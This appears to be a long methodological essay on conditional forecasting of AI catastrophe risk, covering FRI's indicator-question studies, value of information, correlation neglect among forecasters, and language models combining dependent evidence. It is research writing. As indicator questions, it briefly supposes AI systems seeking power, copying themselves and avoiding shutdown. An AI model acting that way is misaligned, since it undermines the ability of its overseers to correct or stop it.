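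The correction matters most for very small estimates. Suppose a reader gives any of the staged arguments a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, and would put the outcome at 20 per cent if it were. The 2043 estimate then rises from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent, six times as high. Carlsmith's rises from 5 to 6.5 per cent, while Soares's falls from 77 to about 71 per cent. Thorstad's total of 0.00002 per cent would become 2 per cent, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. These results depend heavily on the 20 per cent, which has to come from outside the argument. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this probability, P(X|not A), is especially hard to estimate. A second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument is flawed, but a restatement with fewer premises is not independent.

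Forecasters who apply the formula to someone else's total also need to know which doubts that person has already included. Carlsmith says his scenario seems like one very specific way for things to go, and that most people he discusses it with are unusually worried about AI. He tried to allow for both in his six probabilities, so a reader who applied the formula for the same reasons would count them twice.

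## Asking forecasters for conditional probabilities

Critics had to guess the assumptions behind some of the conditional probabilities that Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog published, because the figures didn't show them. A researcher who questions forecasters can ask for the probability of an outcome if an earlier event happens and if it doesn't, check whether the answers are consistent, and learn which events would change a forecaster's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried this with experts and superforecasters who disagree about AI.

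### From interviews to indicator questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe FRI's search for good indicator questions, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change the forecast of a later outcome. The later outcome, U, was near-extinction: AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The work had five steps:

1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated P(U), then thought of events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by a certain year and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, estimated P(U) again on the assumption that it had happened, and usually repeated the exercise for two later dates.
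2. A team of question writers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions, most with precise conditions for a "yes".
3. Eight superforecasters gave quick answers to the questions, at about a minute each. FRI used these answers, along with rankings from five colleagues standing in for the experts, to draw up a shortlist.
4. The same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each.
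5. FRI compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two websites where anyone can forecast.

The question writers had to replace vague fears with events that someone could check. For instance, they asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would have shut many people in some country out of ordinary life. Preventing at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election would count, as would freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of the population for over a year.

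### How much an answer is worth

To compare the questions, FRI calculated their value of information, which is how much a forecaster can expect the answer to change a forecast. A question about event C scores highly if C has a reasonable chance of happening and P(U|C) is far from P(U|not C). The formula is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a change from *p* to *q* it is

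D(*q*, *p*) = *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

A question has the highest possible value of information when its answer reveals whether U itself happens. That maximum is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is P(U). McCaslin and colleagues divide a question's value of information by this maximum. The resulting percentage is the share of the uncertainty about U that the forecaster expects the answer to remove.

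Forecasters X and Y from the first section both gave misbehaviour at scale (B) a probability of 0.15, but they disagreed about automated research (A). X gave A a probability of 0.4, and B a probability of 0.30 if A happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. For X, the value of learning whether A happens is therefore 0.4 × 0.072 + 0.6 × 0.051 = 0.059, which is 14 per cent of the maximum, 0.423. For Y, who thinks A is more likely but less dangerous, it is 3 per cent of the maximum.

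The percentage also lets us compare people who start from very different probabilities. One superforecaster in the study put P(U) at 0.1 per cent and gave the question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life a 0.5 per cent chance of a "yes", but would have raised P(U) to 10 per cent if the answer was "yes". The value of information is only 0.002, about a thirtieth of X's figure, because someone who is almost sure that U won't happen has little left to learn. But it is 25 per cent of the maximum possible for this person.

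### What the comparison found

The superforecasters rated these five questions from the interviews most highly:

| Indicator | Deadline | Average P(C) | Average P(U\|C) / P(U) | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts see no effective response | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
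| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |

The best popular question, whether OpenAI would announce a solution to the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, scored 0.28 per cent. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with a deadline around 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones (p = .025). For later deadlines they were eleven times more informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

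The ninefold difference is between two small numbers, since the average interview question for 2030 was worth only about 1.2 per cent of the maximum. It also depends heavily on the superforecaster whose answer was worth 25 per cent. The other seven superforecasters' answers to that question averaged about 0.5 per cent. By a rough calculation, leaving out the extreme answer would reduce the ratio from nine to about six.

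The selection of questions also favoured the interviews. FRI shortlisted most of the interview questions because they had scored well in the first round, partly with the same eight superforecasters, and chose the others for their popularity. The ratio therefore describes the best of the 75 questions better than a typical one. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that forecasting websites don't set out to find informative questions, so it is unsurprising that a deliberate search did better.

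The superforecasters' judgements were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the value of their one-minute answers and the value of their 20-minute answers was 0.03. In the first round, all the superforecasters gave the question about deep learning revenue no value, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. The first round may therefore have eliminated good questions. As a check, FRI had included a randomly chosen low-scoring question, about AI systems buying goods on their own, and the experts ranked it second among the 2030 questions.

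Even if its score were stable, a question could still be a poor warning sign, because the value of information measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong about what the event would mean. McCaslin and colleagues note that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years, and that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. They suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether their forecasts change as they predicted.

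### Checking that the answers fit together

A forecaster's answers must satisfy the rule

P(U) = P(U|C) × P(C) + P(U|not C) × P(not C)

Suppose a forecaster gives the first row of answers below.

| | P(U) | P(C) | P(U\|C) | Implied P(U\|not C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 1% | 30% | 5% | −0.7% |
| Corrected by lowering P(U\|C) | 1% | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Corrected by raising P(U) | 1.85% | 30% | 5% | 0.5% |

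The first row is impossible because the worlds in which C happens contribute 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 per cent, to P(U), which the row gives as 1 per cent. Forecasters in FRI's study often made this mistake at first. The survey software checked whether P(U) was greater than P(U|C) × P(C), and prompted them to revise their answers if it wasn't.

FRI calculated P(U|not C) from the other three answers. Asking for it separately would have made the check stricter. A forecaster with the second row's first three answers might put P(U|not C) at 0.9 per cent. The total would then be 1.2 per cent, not 1 per cent, and the forecaster would have to reconsider at least one answer.

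When a forecaster's conditional and unconditional answers conflict, the law of total probability doesn't determine which to change. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues that the conditional answers can improve the original estimate. In its example, someone first puts P(U) at 10 per cent, then thinks about a related event and arrives at 13 per cent. They would get 13 per cent if they gave the event a probability of 0.4, and U a probability of 0.25 if the event happens and 0.05 if it doesn't, since 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13.

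They leave such inconsistencies in place when they calculate the value of information, because they assume that an event which changed the forecaster's mind must be informative. But this confuses the benefit of thinking about a question with the benefit of learning its answer. Suppose the forecaster had arrived at a 13 per cent probability of U both with and without the event. The event would then have no bearing on U, yet the formula would still give it 1.4 per cent of the maximum value, as much as the fifth question in FRI's table. It is safer to settle on a consistent set of answers before doing the calculation.

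Consistent answers can still be bad. A forecaster who gives the same P(U) whether or not C happens will always pass the consistency check, even if C and U share a factor that should link them.

### Indicators that overlap

The values of several questions can't be added together, because the answer to one may reveal much of what another would. Suppose X can't directly observe whether AI systems do most AI research, but can watch for two signs of it: a large developer halves its research staff, and AI systems write most of the papers at a leading conference. Each sign has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false, and A screens off both signs from B and from each other. Each sign is worth 4.9 per cent of the maximum on its own. Together they are worth 7.3 per cent, not 9.8, because seeing one sign already raises X's probability for the other. The combined value of such signs can't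 exceed the 14 per cent that A itself is worth, however many X collects.

Two questions can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If a catastrophe is likely only when a system is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, neither fact may be alarming by itself. Suppose the two facts are independent, each has an even chance of being true, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.40 when both are true and 0.02 otherwise. Learning either one alone is then worth 14 per cent of the maximum, and learning both is worth 32 per cent.

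FRI investigated such combinations in a further survey, which seven of the superforecasters answered. The survey used four of the questions in the table, leaving out deep learning revenue, and listed all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" answers. The superforecasters gave the combinations probabilities that added up to 100 per cent, and estimated P(U) for each combination. Their average P(U) would be 10.7 times its original value if all four answers were "yes", and 0.3 times if all four were "no".

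Multiplying the four separate ratios from the main survey would instead raise P(U) about 1,400 times. The superforecasters' average P(U) in that survey was 0.25 per cent, so the result would be a probability of about 350 per cent. Overlap only partly explains this absurd result. One or two extreme answers also inflated the two largest ratios, and FRI averaged the second survey differently. Still, anyone who used the published ratios to update on the four events one at a time would make this mistake.

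The exercise may also have changed the forecasts. Between the two surveys, one superforecaster raised P(U) from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and another from 1 to 4.2 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the two did so because of news about AI or because they had thought through the combinations.

### Learning that something happened and making it happen

The conditional probabilities in a scenario tree describe what to expect after learning that an event has happened, but someone choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if they caused the event. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) illustrates the difference with an election. A bad economy might help the Democrats win in 2026 and continue into 2027. Their victory would then be evidence of a bad economy in 2027, even if their policies did nothing to harm it.

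The same thing can happen with a law requiring AI developers to obtain a licence. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of alarming signs that AI systems are dangerous. The legislature has an 80 per cent chance of passing the law if the signs appear and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. In either case the law halves the risk of a disaster, from 20 to 10 per cent if the signs appear and from 2 to 1 per cent if they don't.

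| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster, on learning what the legislature did | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Risk of disaster, if someone could decide the matter today | 3.7% | 7.4% |

News that the law has passed should make a forecaster more worried, because it suggests that the alarming signs have appeared. A legislator who used the first row to guide policy would vote against a law that halves the risk. The second row keeps the probability of the signs at 30 per cent whether or not the law passes.

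Both rows are valid, the first for a scenario tree and the second for comparing policies. McCaslin and colleagues allowed any connection between an indicator and the outcome, and did not ask the experts which connections were causal. Their highest-scoring questions may therefore be good to monitor, but the scores don't show that preventing those events would reduce the risk.

One remedy, which Alexander heard from people at FRI, is to include the other relevant facts in the conditions. A forecaster could compare worlds with and without the law twice, once assuming the signs appear and once assuming they don't. But the conditions should include only facts that the law doesn't affect. If the law works by keeping dangerous systems off the market, comparing only worlds with the same number of dangerous systems would hide its benefit.

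### Which questions divided the two sides

An indicator can be important to one forecaster and nearly worthless to another. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to look for the sources of their disagreement. The institute's summary, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reports that over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25 to 20 per cent among the concerned and from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not why their forecasts changed.

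One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned participants would become less worried if it was no. Yet for the median pair of participants, learning the answer would close an expected 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5 per cent.

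Most other questions appealed to only one group. The concerned group's top questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI capabilities, though often discussed, made little difference to either group.

A single question could explain the whole gap only if both sides agreed on how much risk each answer implied. Suppose they agreed that the risk was 25 per cent if some event C happened and 0.1 per cent if it didn't. The concerned group would then have to give C a probability of about 80 per cent to reach its overall estimate of 20 per cent, and the sceptics would have to give it less than 0.1 per cent to reach theirs. However, both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance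 in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, with medians of 88 per cent for the concerned and 90 per cent for the sceptics. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

The conditional-trees study found a similar difference. Its experts rated the question of whether there would still be no aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070 at almost 15 per cent of the maximum value, but the superforecasters rated it at 0.4 per cent. This isn't independent confirmation, because all eight superforecasters had taken part in the earlier project, and FRI recruited the experts from its list of candidates.

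### When "best match" becomes a probability

The dispute over FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows how easily a reported answer can fail to match the question forecasters were asked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the panel, included a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. FRI announced that the average expert saw a 28 per cent chance of slow progress and a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, finds new cures for cancer and outcompetes any human software engineer.

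FRI had instead asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress. Bouchard (2025) raised several objections to this question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

The three scenarios don't cover every possibility. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. An expert who expected less progress than that still had to treat "slow" as the best match. Bouchard also suspected that calling so much progress "slow" would raise the experts' expectations. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the panel could understand what "best matching" meant, and that some people thought the slow scenario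 had already arrived. He agreed that FRI should have included the qualification when it reported the results.

Bouchard's later objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 per cent chance of winning. The expected share for "rapid" depends on three separate judgements:

expected share = P(rapid) × share if rapid + P(not rapid) × share if not rapid

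An expert who gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expects 80 per cent of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't, should predict that 24 per cent of the panel will choose it. An expert who gives it only a 5 per cent chance should make about the same prediction if they expect those shares to be 80 and 21 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the prediction alone how likely an expert thinks rapid progress is.

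Murphy defended the format because it lets FRI reward accurate answers even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. FRI could have kept this advantage and also asked the experts directly for their own probabilities. In December 2025 FRI changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The original wording could mislead anyone who used the result in a scenario tree. Suppose the rapid scenario has a 23 per cent chance of being the best match of the three, which includes a 10 per cent chance of coming true in full. The risk of a catastrophe is 30 per cent if it comes true in full and 10 per cent if it is only the best match. The correct path probability is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.13 × 0.10, or 4.3 per cent. A forecaster who imagined the full scenario when estimating the risk, and then multiplied by 23 per cent,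 would get 6.9 per cent.

### How to put the questions

An interviewer should ask for P(U) before discussing any indicators, to record the forecaster's initial view. The interviewer can then follow the tree from its root, asking for the probability of C, the probability of U if C happens, and the probability of U if it doesn't. The interviewer should show the total that these answers imply only after the forecaster has given all three. FRI's interviewers asked for P(U|C) but not P(C), and afterwards thought they should have asked for both. Without P(C), they couldn't calculate how valuable each interviewee's own indicator was.

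Each question should specify exactly what the forecaster is to assume. "If there is no aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070" covers both a world full of misaligned systems and a world in which nobody has built artificial general intelligence. FRI's superforecasters lowered P(U) slightly on this assumption, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were thinking of the second world. A clearer question would separate the two cases, give the date on which the forecaster learns the news, and specify whether to assume that someone brought the event about or only that it happened.

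The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. Bouchard cites a 2023 FRI survey in which the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. An interviewer who needs a very small conditional probability should therefore try both forms and ask about any large difference.

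Asking for reasons before numbers also helps. Das's *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* draws on work by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people often judge such probabilities by running a simulation in their heads. If the condition, C, conflicts with what they believe about the world, they have to change those beliefs before the simulation can start. Asking "what must have happened for C to come true?" gives them a chance to make those changes and lets the interviewer see whether they have.

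The interviewer should then ask what evidence each number is based on, because no one can tell from the numbers alone whether a forecaster has counted the same report at two stages.

These interviews take time, and the number of questions grows quickly as factors are added. Das gives the example of a company whose efficiency depends on staff morale, training and management, each with five possible levels. An expert would have to consider 125 combinations, and would probably become tired and inconsistent. Some combinations, such as high morale among untrained staff with incompetent managers, would also be hard to imagine. Das instead asks about one factor at a time, with the others at whatever levels the expert thinks most likely to accompany it. This requires only 15 questions, and Das estimates the remaining combinations using a weighted average of the answers. This is risky for studying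 catastrophes, because an average can't show that an unusual combination is worse than all the cases the expert considered.

### AI systems as conditional forecasters

AI systems don't get tired, and they can answer questions about thousands of combinations at little cost. In November 2026, Alexander reported that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that several companies also sell conditional forecasts. But about a year earlier, FRI had tested AI systems on both kinds of question and found that they did significantly worse on the conditional ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what conditional questions mean.

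People at FRI told Alexander they thought AI systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, but that they expect gradual improvement. They would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. FRI is preparing a test that should give a clearer answer within months. Alexander's account comes from conversations and includes no scores, so there is little basis yet for trusting an AI system's conditional probabilities as much as its ordinary forecasts.

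Causal questions are even harder to test, because nobody can rerun history with a different policy. FRI's solution is to use *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play from that point many times to see how the change affects the range of outcomes. They can compare the results with the AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Real politics is much harder to predict than a game, but the test could still show whether a system confuses the three kinds of question.

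Another problem with scenario trees about AI is that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in the field. Alexander gives the example of a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of mathematics problems) that year. If a forecaster underestimates progress at the first stage, careful conditional probabilities at the later stages won't correct the error.

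AI systems may already be useful for suggesting which questions to ask. At a 2023 forecasting conference, Agrawal and her colleague had half of the participants write indicator questions about topics such as the future of same-sex marriage, and the other half judge them. The judges also rated questions from a version of GPT-3.5 that the two researchers had trained for the task, without knowing which questions were the model's. On average, the model's questions scored as more informative than the humans'. However, the test was very small, the model is now old, and the scores relied on the judges' estimates of how much the answers would change their own minds. FRI measured its 75 questions the same way.

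## Combining forecasters who share the same evidence

Forecasting panels produce many estimates of the same stage, and someone has to combine them. People who forecast AI often read the same reports, talk to one another and come from the same few communities, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters. Treating their estimates as independent is called correlation neglect, and it is another way of counting evidence twice.

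### How many independent forecasters a panel is worth

According to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose that *k* forecasters estimate the same quantity, such as the year in which AI systems will do most AI research. Their errors are normally distributed with the same variance, and the errors of any two of them have the same correlation, ρ. The panel is then worth

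k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. This is its effective number of sources. For ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, it is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

The formula comes from the error of the panel's average. If each forecaster's error has a variance of 1, the average of *k* forecasters has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. The first term is the error they all share, which averaging can't reduce, and the second is their individual error, which shrinks as the panel grows. The average of *n* independent forecasters has an error variance of 1/n, so setting this equal to the panel's variance and solving for *n* gives the formula. In the example, the panel's variance is 0.5 + 0.05, nearly all of it from shared error.

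| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A panel whose members' errors have a correlation of ρ can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent forecasters, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand forecasters are worth less than two independent ones. Adding an eleventh forecaster like the other ten would raise the panel's worth from 1.82 to 1.83, while adding one whose errors are independent of theirs could raise it to 2.82. Reaching 2.82 requires giving the independent forecaster about 35 per cent of the weight. A simple average gives her 9 per cent, and the panel is then worth only 2.16.

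The right value of ρ is hard to know. One can't infer it from agreement, because good forecasters with independent information would also tend to agree. It depends on whether the forecasters make the same mistakes, which one can measure only on questions with known answers. Few long-range questions about AI have known answers, so one usually has to guess ρ from what the forecasters have read and whom they have talked to.

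### How people respond to shared sources

Suppose four analysts estimate how many years remain until AI systems do most AI research. Their own estimates are 4, 10, 12 and 14 years, which average 10. But before publishing, the last three read the first analyst's report and average its estimate with their own. The published estimates are 4, 7, 8 and 9, which average 7. The first analyst's estimate now has 62.5 per cent of the weight in the average instead of 25. A reader who knows how the analysts arrived at their figures can recover the original estimates by doubling each of the last three published figures and subtracting 4.

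Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found experimentally that many people fail to allow for this kind of repetition. Their beliefs swing too far in response to retold stories, although the size of the bias varies considerably between people. Most participants had the necessary computational skills, but many approached the problem in the wrong way once it became moderately complex. Enke and Zimmermann also found that directing people's attention to the correlation and the underlying independent signals had large effects on their beliefs. An earlier working version (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013) included an experimental asset market, where the bias affected the market's overall results and didn't cancel out between traders.

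This supports asking each member of a panel for their sources and their own estimate before they see anyone else's. But a list of sources may not be enough. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish shared evidence, direct communication and shared backgrounds. All three can produce the same correlation between reports, but they need different corrections. If two forecasters rely on one laboratory report, the report should count once. If one forecaster has read the other's forecast, the correction depends on who wrote first. If both trained in the same field, they may share blind spots even when they use different evidence. Pilditch and colleagues add that the usual Bayesian methods work for a few sources but can't yet represent a social network in which the sources also talk to one another. An exact correction therefore isn't available for most communities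 of AI forecasters.

### When dependent sources are worth more

Dependence doesn't always weaken evidence. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) gives the example of two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. Sabotage has a prior probability of 50 per cent, and each expert working alone is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If Bailey sees Campbell's report before writing her own, her error rate halves to 10 per cent when Campbell is right and doubles to 40 per cent when Campbell is wrong.

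| Reports received | Probability of sabotage if Bailey worked alone | Probability if she saw Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey says sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Both say sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey says sabotage, Campbell says not | 50% | 60% |

Taken alone, Bailey's report is stronger evidence if she has seen Campbell's, because he is usually right and his report helps her. When the two agree, her report is stronger evidence if she hasn't seen his, because otherwise she may have partly copied him. When they disagree, her report is stronger evidence if she has seen his, as with the eyewitness who knew about the DNA match and still didn't recognise the suspect. Similarly, a forecaster who has read the best case for fast AI progress and still expects slow progress may deserve more weight than one who has never read it.

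In the 2018 experiment, 200 people in the United States considered this case. They first estimated how seeing Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate, then judged whether the evidence for sabotage was stronger, weaker or no different because Bailey had seen it. Pilditch and colleagues calculated the answer that each person's estimates implied. When the two experts agreed, 46 per cent of participants gave that answer, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 34 per cent with only Bailey's report and 36 per cent with conflicting reports, no better than guessing. People generally preferred independent reports even when their own estimates implied the opposite.

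The test was demanding, though, because someone who answered that seeing Campbell's report made no difference would have been nearly right. The median participant thought Bailey's error rate would be 15 per cent after a correct report and 36 per cent after an incorrect one. With those figures, seeing Campbell's report raises the probability of sabotage only from 80 to 81 per cent when Bailey alone has reported, and from 50 to 52 per cent when the experts disagree.

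Repeating one test can also be better than using two different tests if nobody knows how reliable the tests are. Suppose a new test for hidden misbehaviour in AI systems has a 20 per cent chance of working perfectly. Otherwise it raises the alarm at random, one time in five. Two alarms from the same test multiply the odds of misbehaviour by 7.25, while one alarm from each of two such tests multiplies them by about 5.1. The second alarm from the same test is evidence that the test works, since a useless test would rarely raise the alarm twice. If each test had a 50 per cent chance of working, alarms from two different tests would be stronger evidence than two alarms from the same test.

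### Telling language models to count each source once

A simple remedy for double counting is to count every source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this remedy on AI language models, using problems for which they could calculate the right answer. Each problem concerned a claim with a prior probability of 25, 50 or 75 per cent of being true. Two sources made three reports each, and every report had a 65 per cent chance of being correct. Dependence, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source, was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The instructions gave the models all these figures and explained how the reports were generated.

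The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and the probability they produce starting from even odds. The last two columns compare two simple rules by their average squared distance from the correct probability.

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Resulting probability | Error from counting only each source's first report | Error from counting every report as independent |
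|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65% | 0 | 0.030 |

At a dependence of 0.3, each source is right about 75 per cent of the time, and each report has about a 20 per cent chance of stating the opposite of what its source shows. The second agreeing report counts as 0.53 of an independent report, and the third as 0.18. Three agreeing reports make it fairly clear what the source shows, but the source may be wrong, so no number of agreeing reports from it could raise the probability above 75 per cent. Clemen and Winkler's formula gives slightly higher totals for three reports, 1.9 at a dependence of 0.3 and 1.4 at 0.6, because it assumes continuous estimates with normal errors.

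Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such problems to four models, first without special advice and then with an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. Without the instruction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability nearly every time. Following it perfectly made them less accurate wherever the reports were not complete copies. When the reports were independent, their average error rose from almost zero to 0.044, about a third of the error that remains even with perfect calculation because the reports can mislead.

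Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave agreeing reports too much weight. It treated three fully dependent reports as worth 2.9 independent ones. The instruction reduced its error by 0.030 when dependence was complete and by 0.010 when it was 0.6. But it increased the error by 0.007 at 0.3 and by 0.030 at zero, because the model then discarded useful reports. GPT-6 Luna had the opposite bias and stayed too close to the prior probability. The instruction still reduced its error on independent reports from 0.079 to 0.065, although Luna hardly followed it, giving the rule's answer in only one of the 415 problems where that answer differed from the prior. The instruction seems to have helped by moving Luna away from the prior, not by correcting double counting.

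Discounting can therefore go too far. At a dependence of 0.3, counting each source once did more harm than ignoring the dependence. Much of the harm came from using only each source's earliest report. A rule that counts the majority of each source's three reports as one report has an error of only 0.005 at the same dependence. Someone combining forecasts could likewise group the forecasters who share a source and use the group's typical answer, which would discard less information than picking one member.

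A less strict instruction told the models that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source may still add something, and that they should avoid both errors. It did almost no harm. The largest average loss for any model at any level of dependence was 0.0002. But at full dependence Haiku gained only 0.003, a tenth of what it gained from the stricter rule.

When Shao and colleagues gave Opus and Sol exact figures, both models matched the fully informed answer in all 998 problems. When they described the dependence only in words, the models matched it in 319 and 435 problems, respectively. People who combine AI forecasts don't have such exact figures, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a blanket rule can fail than that models can judge how much real forecasters depend on one another.

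### Averaging whole paths or separate stages

Averaging forecasters' probabilities at each stage of a tree can give a different path probability from averaging their probabilities for the whole path. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two stages a probability of 0.9, and another gives each stage 0.1. Their path probabilities are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging each stage first gives 0.5 for both stages and a path probability of 0.25.

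The difference is the covariance, which measures how far the forecasters' answers to the two questions rise and fall together:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

Here the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It is positive because the forecaster who gives a high probability at the first stage also gives a high one at the second. If one forecaster had answered 0.9 for the first stage and 0.1 for the second, and the other had answered the reverse, the covariance would be −0.16. Averaging their path probabilities would then give 0.09, while averaging each stage first and multiplying the results would still give 0.25.

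Whether to average the forecasters' probabilities for whole paths or for each stage depends on why they disagree. If they have different views of the world and one of those views is probably right throughout, the path probabilities should be averaged. Averaging each stage separately treats who is right at the first stage as unrelated to who is right at the second, which ignores a common factor, as in the earlier example of hard and easy alignment.

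Someone who wants a single tree can still calculate its branch probabilities from the averaged paths. The first stage gets 0.5. If it happens, the weights on the two forecasters change from 1:1 to 9:1, because one gave it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The second stage should then get 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the path probability is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. A tree with 0.5 at both stages would misrepresent the panel's beliefs by giving the path a probability of 0.25.

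Averaging by stage makes more sense when forecasters are experts on different things. If a chip engineer knows about the first stage and a political scientist about the second, the best approach is to use each person's estimate only for the stage they know. Averaging their probabilities for the whole path would also include each person's amateur guess about the other's stage.

The same choice arises when the disagreement is between theories. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that AI systems are conscious from 13 different perspectives on consciousness. It calculates a result for each perspective separately, then averages the results, weighted by how plausible experts find each perspective. This keeps each perspective consistent, so if biology is very important under one of them, it stays very important throughout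 that perspective's calculation.

Neither order corrects for shared evidence. Suppose eight forecasters who rely on the same arguments give a path probability of 0.81, and two with independent information give 0.01. With equal weights, the average is 0.65. If the errors of the eight have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters under Clemen and Winkler's formula, and the average falls to 0.39. The formula is only a rough guide here, because errors in probabilities aren't normally distributed, but it shows how much the result can depend on the number of like-minded people on a panel.

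### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a Future Fund contest, shows how much the method of combining forecasts can matter. Its best estimate for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, once artificial general intelligence exists, is 1.6 per cent. But the 42 people whose survey answers it uses gave an average of 23.2 per cent when asked for this risk directly.

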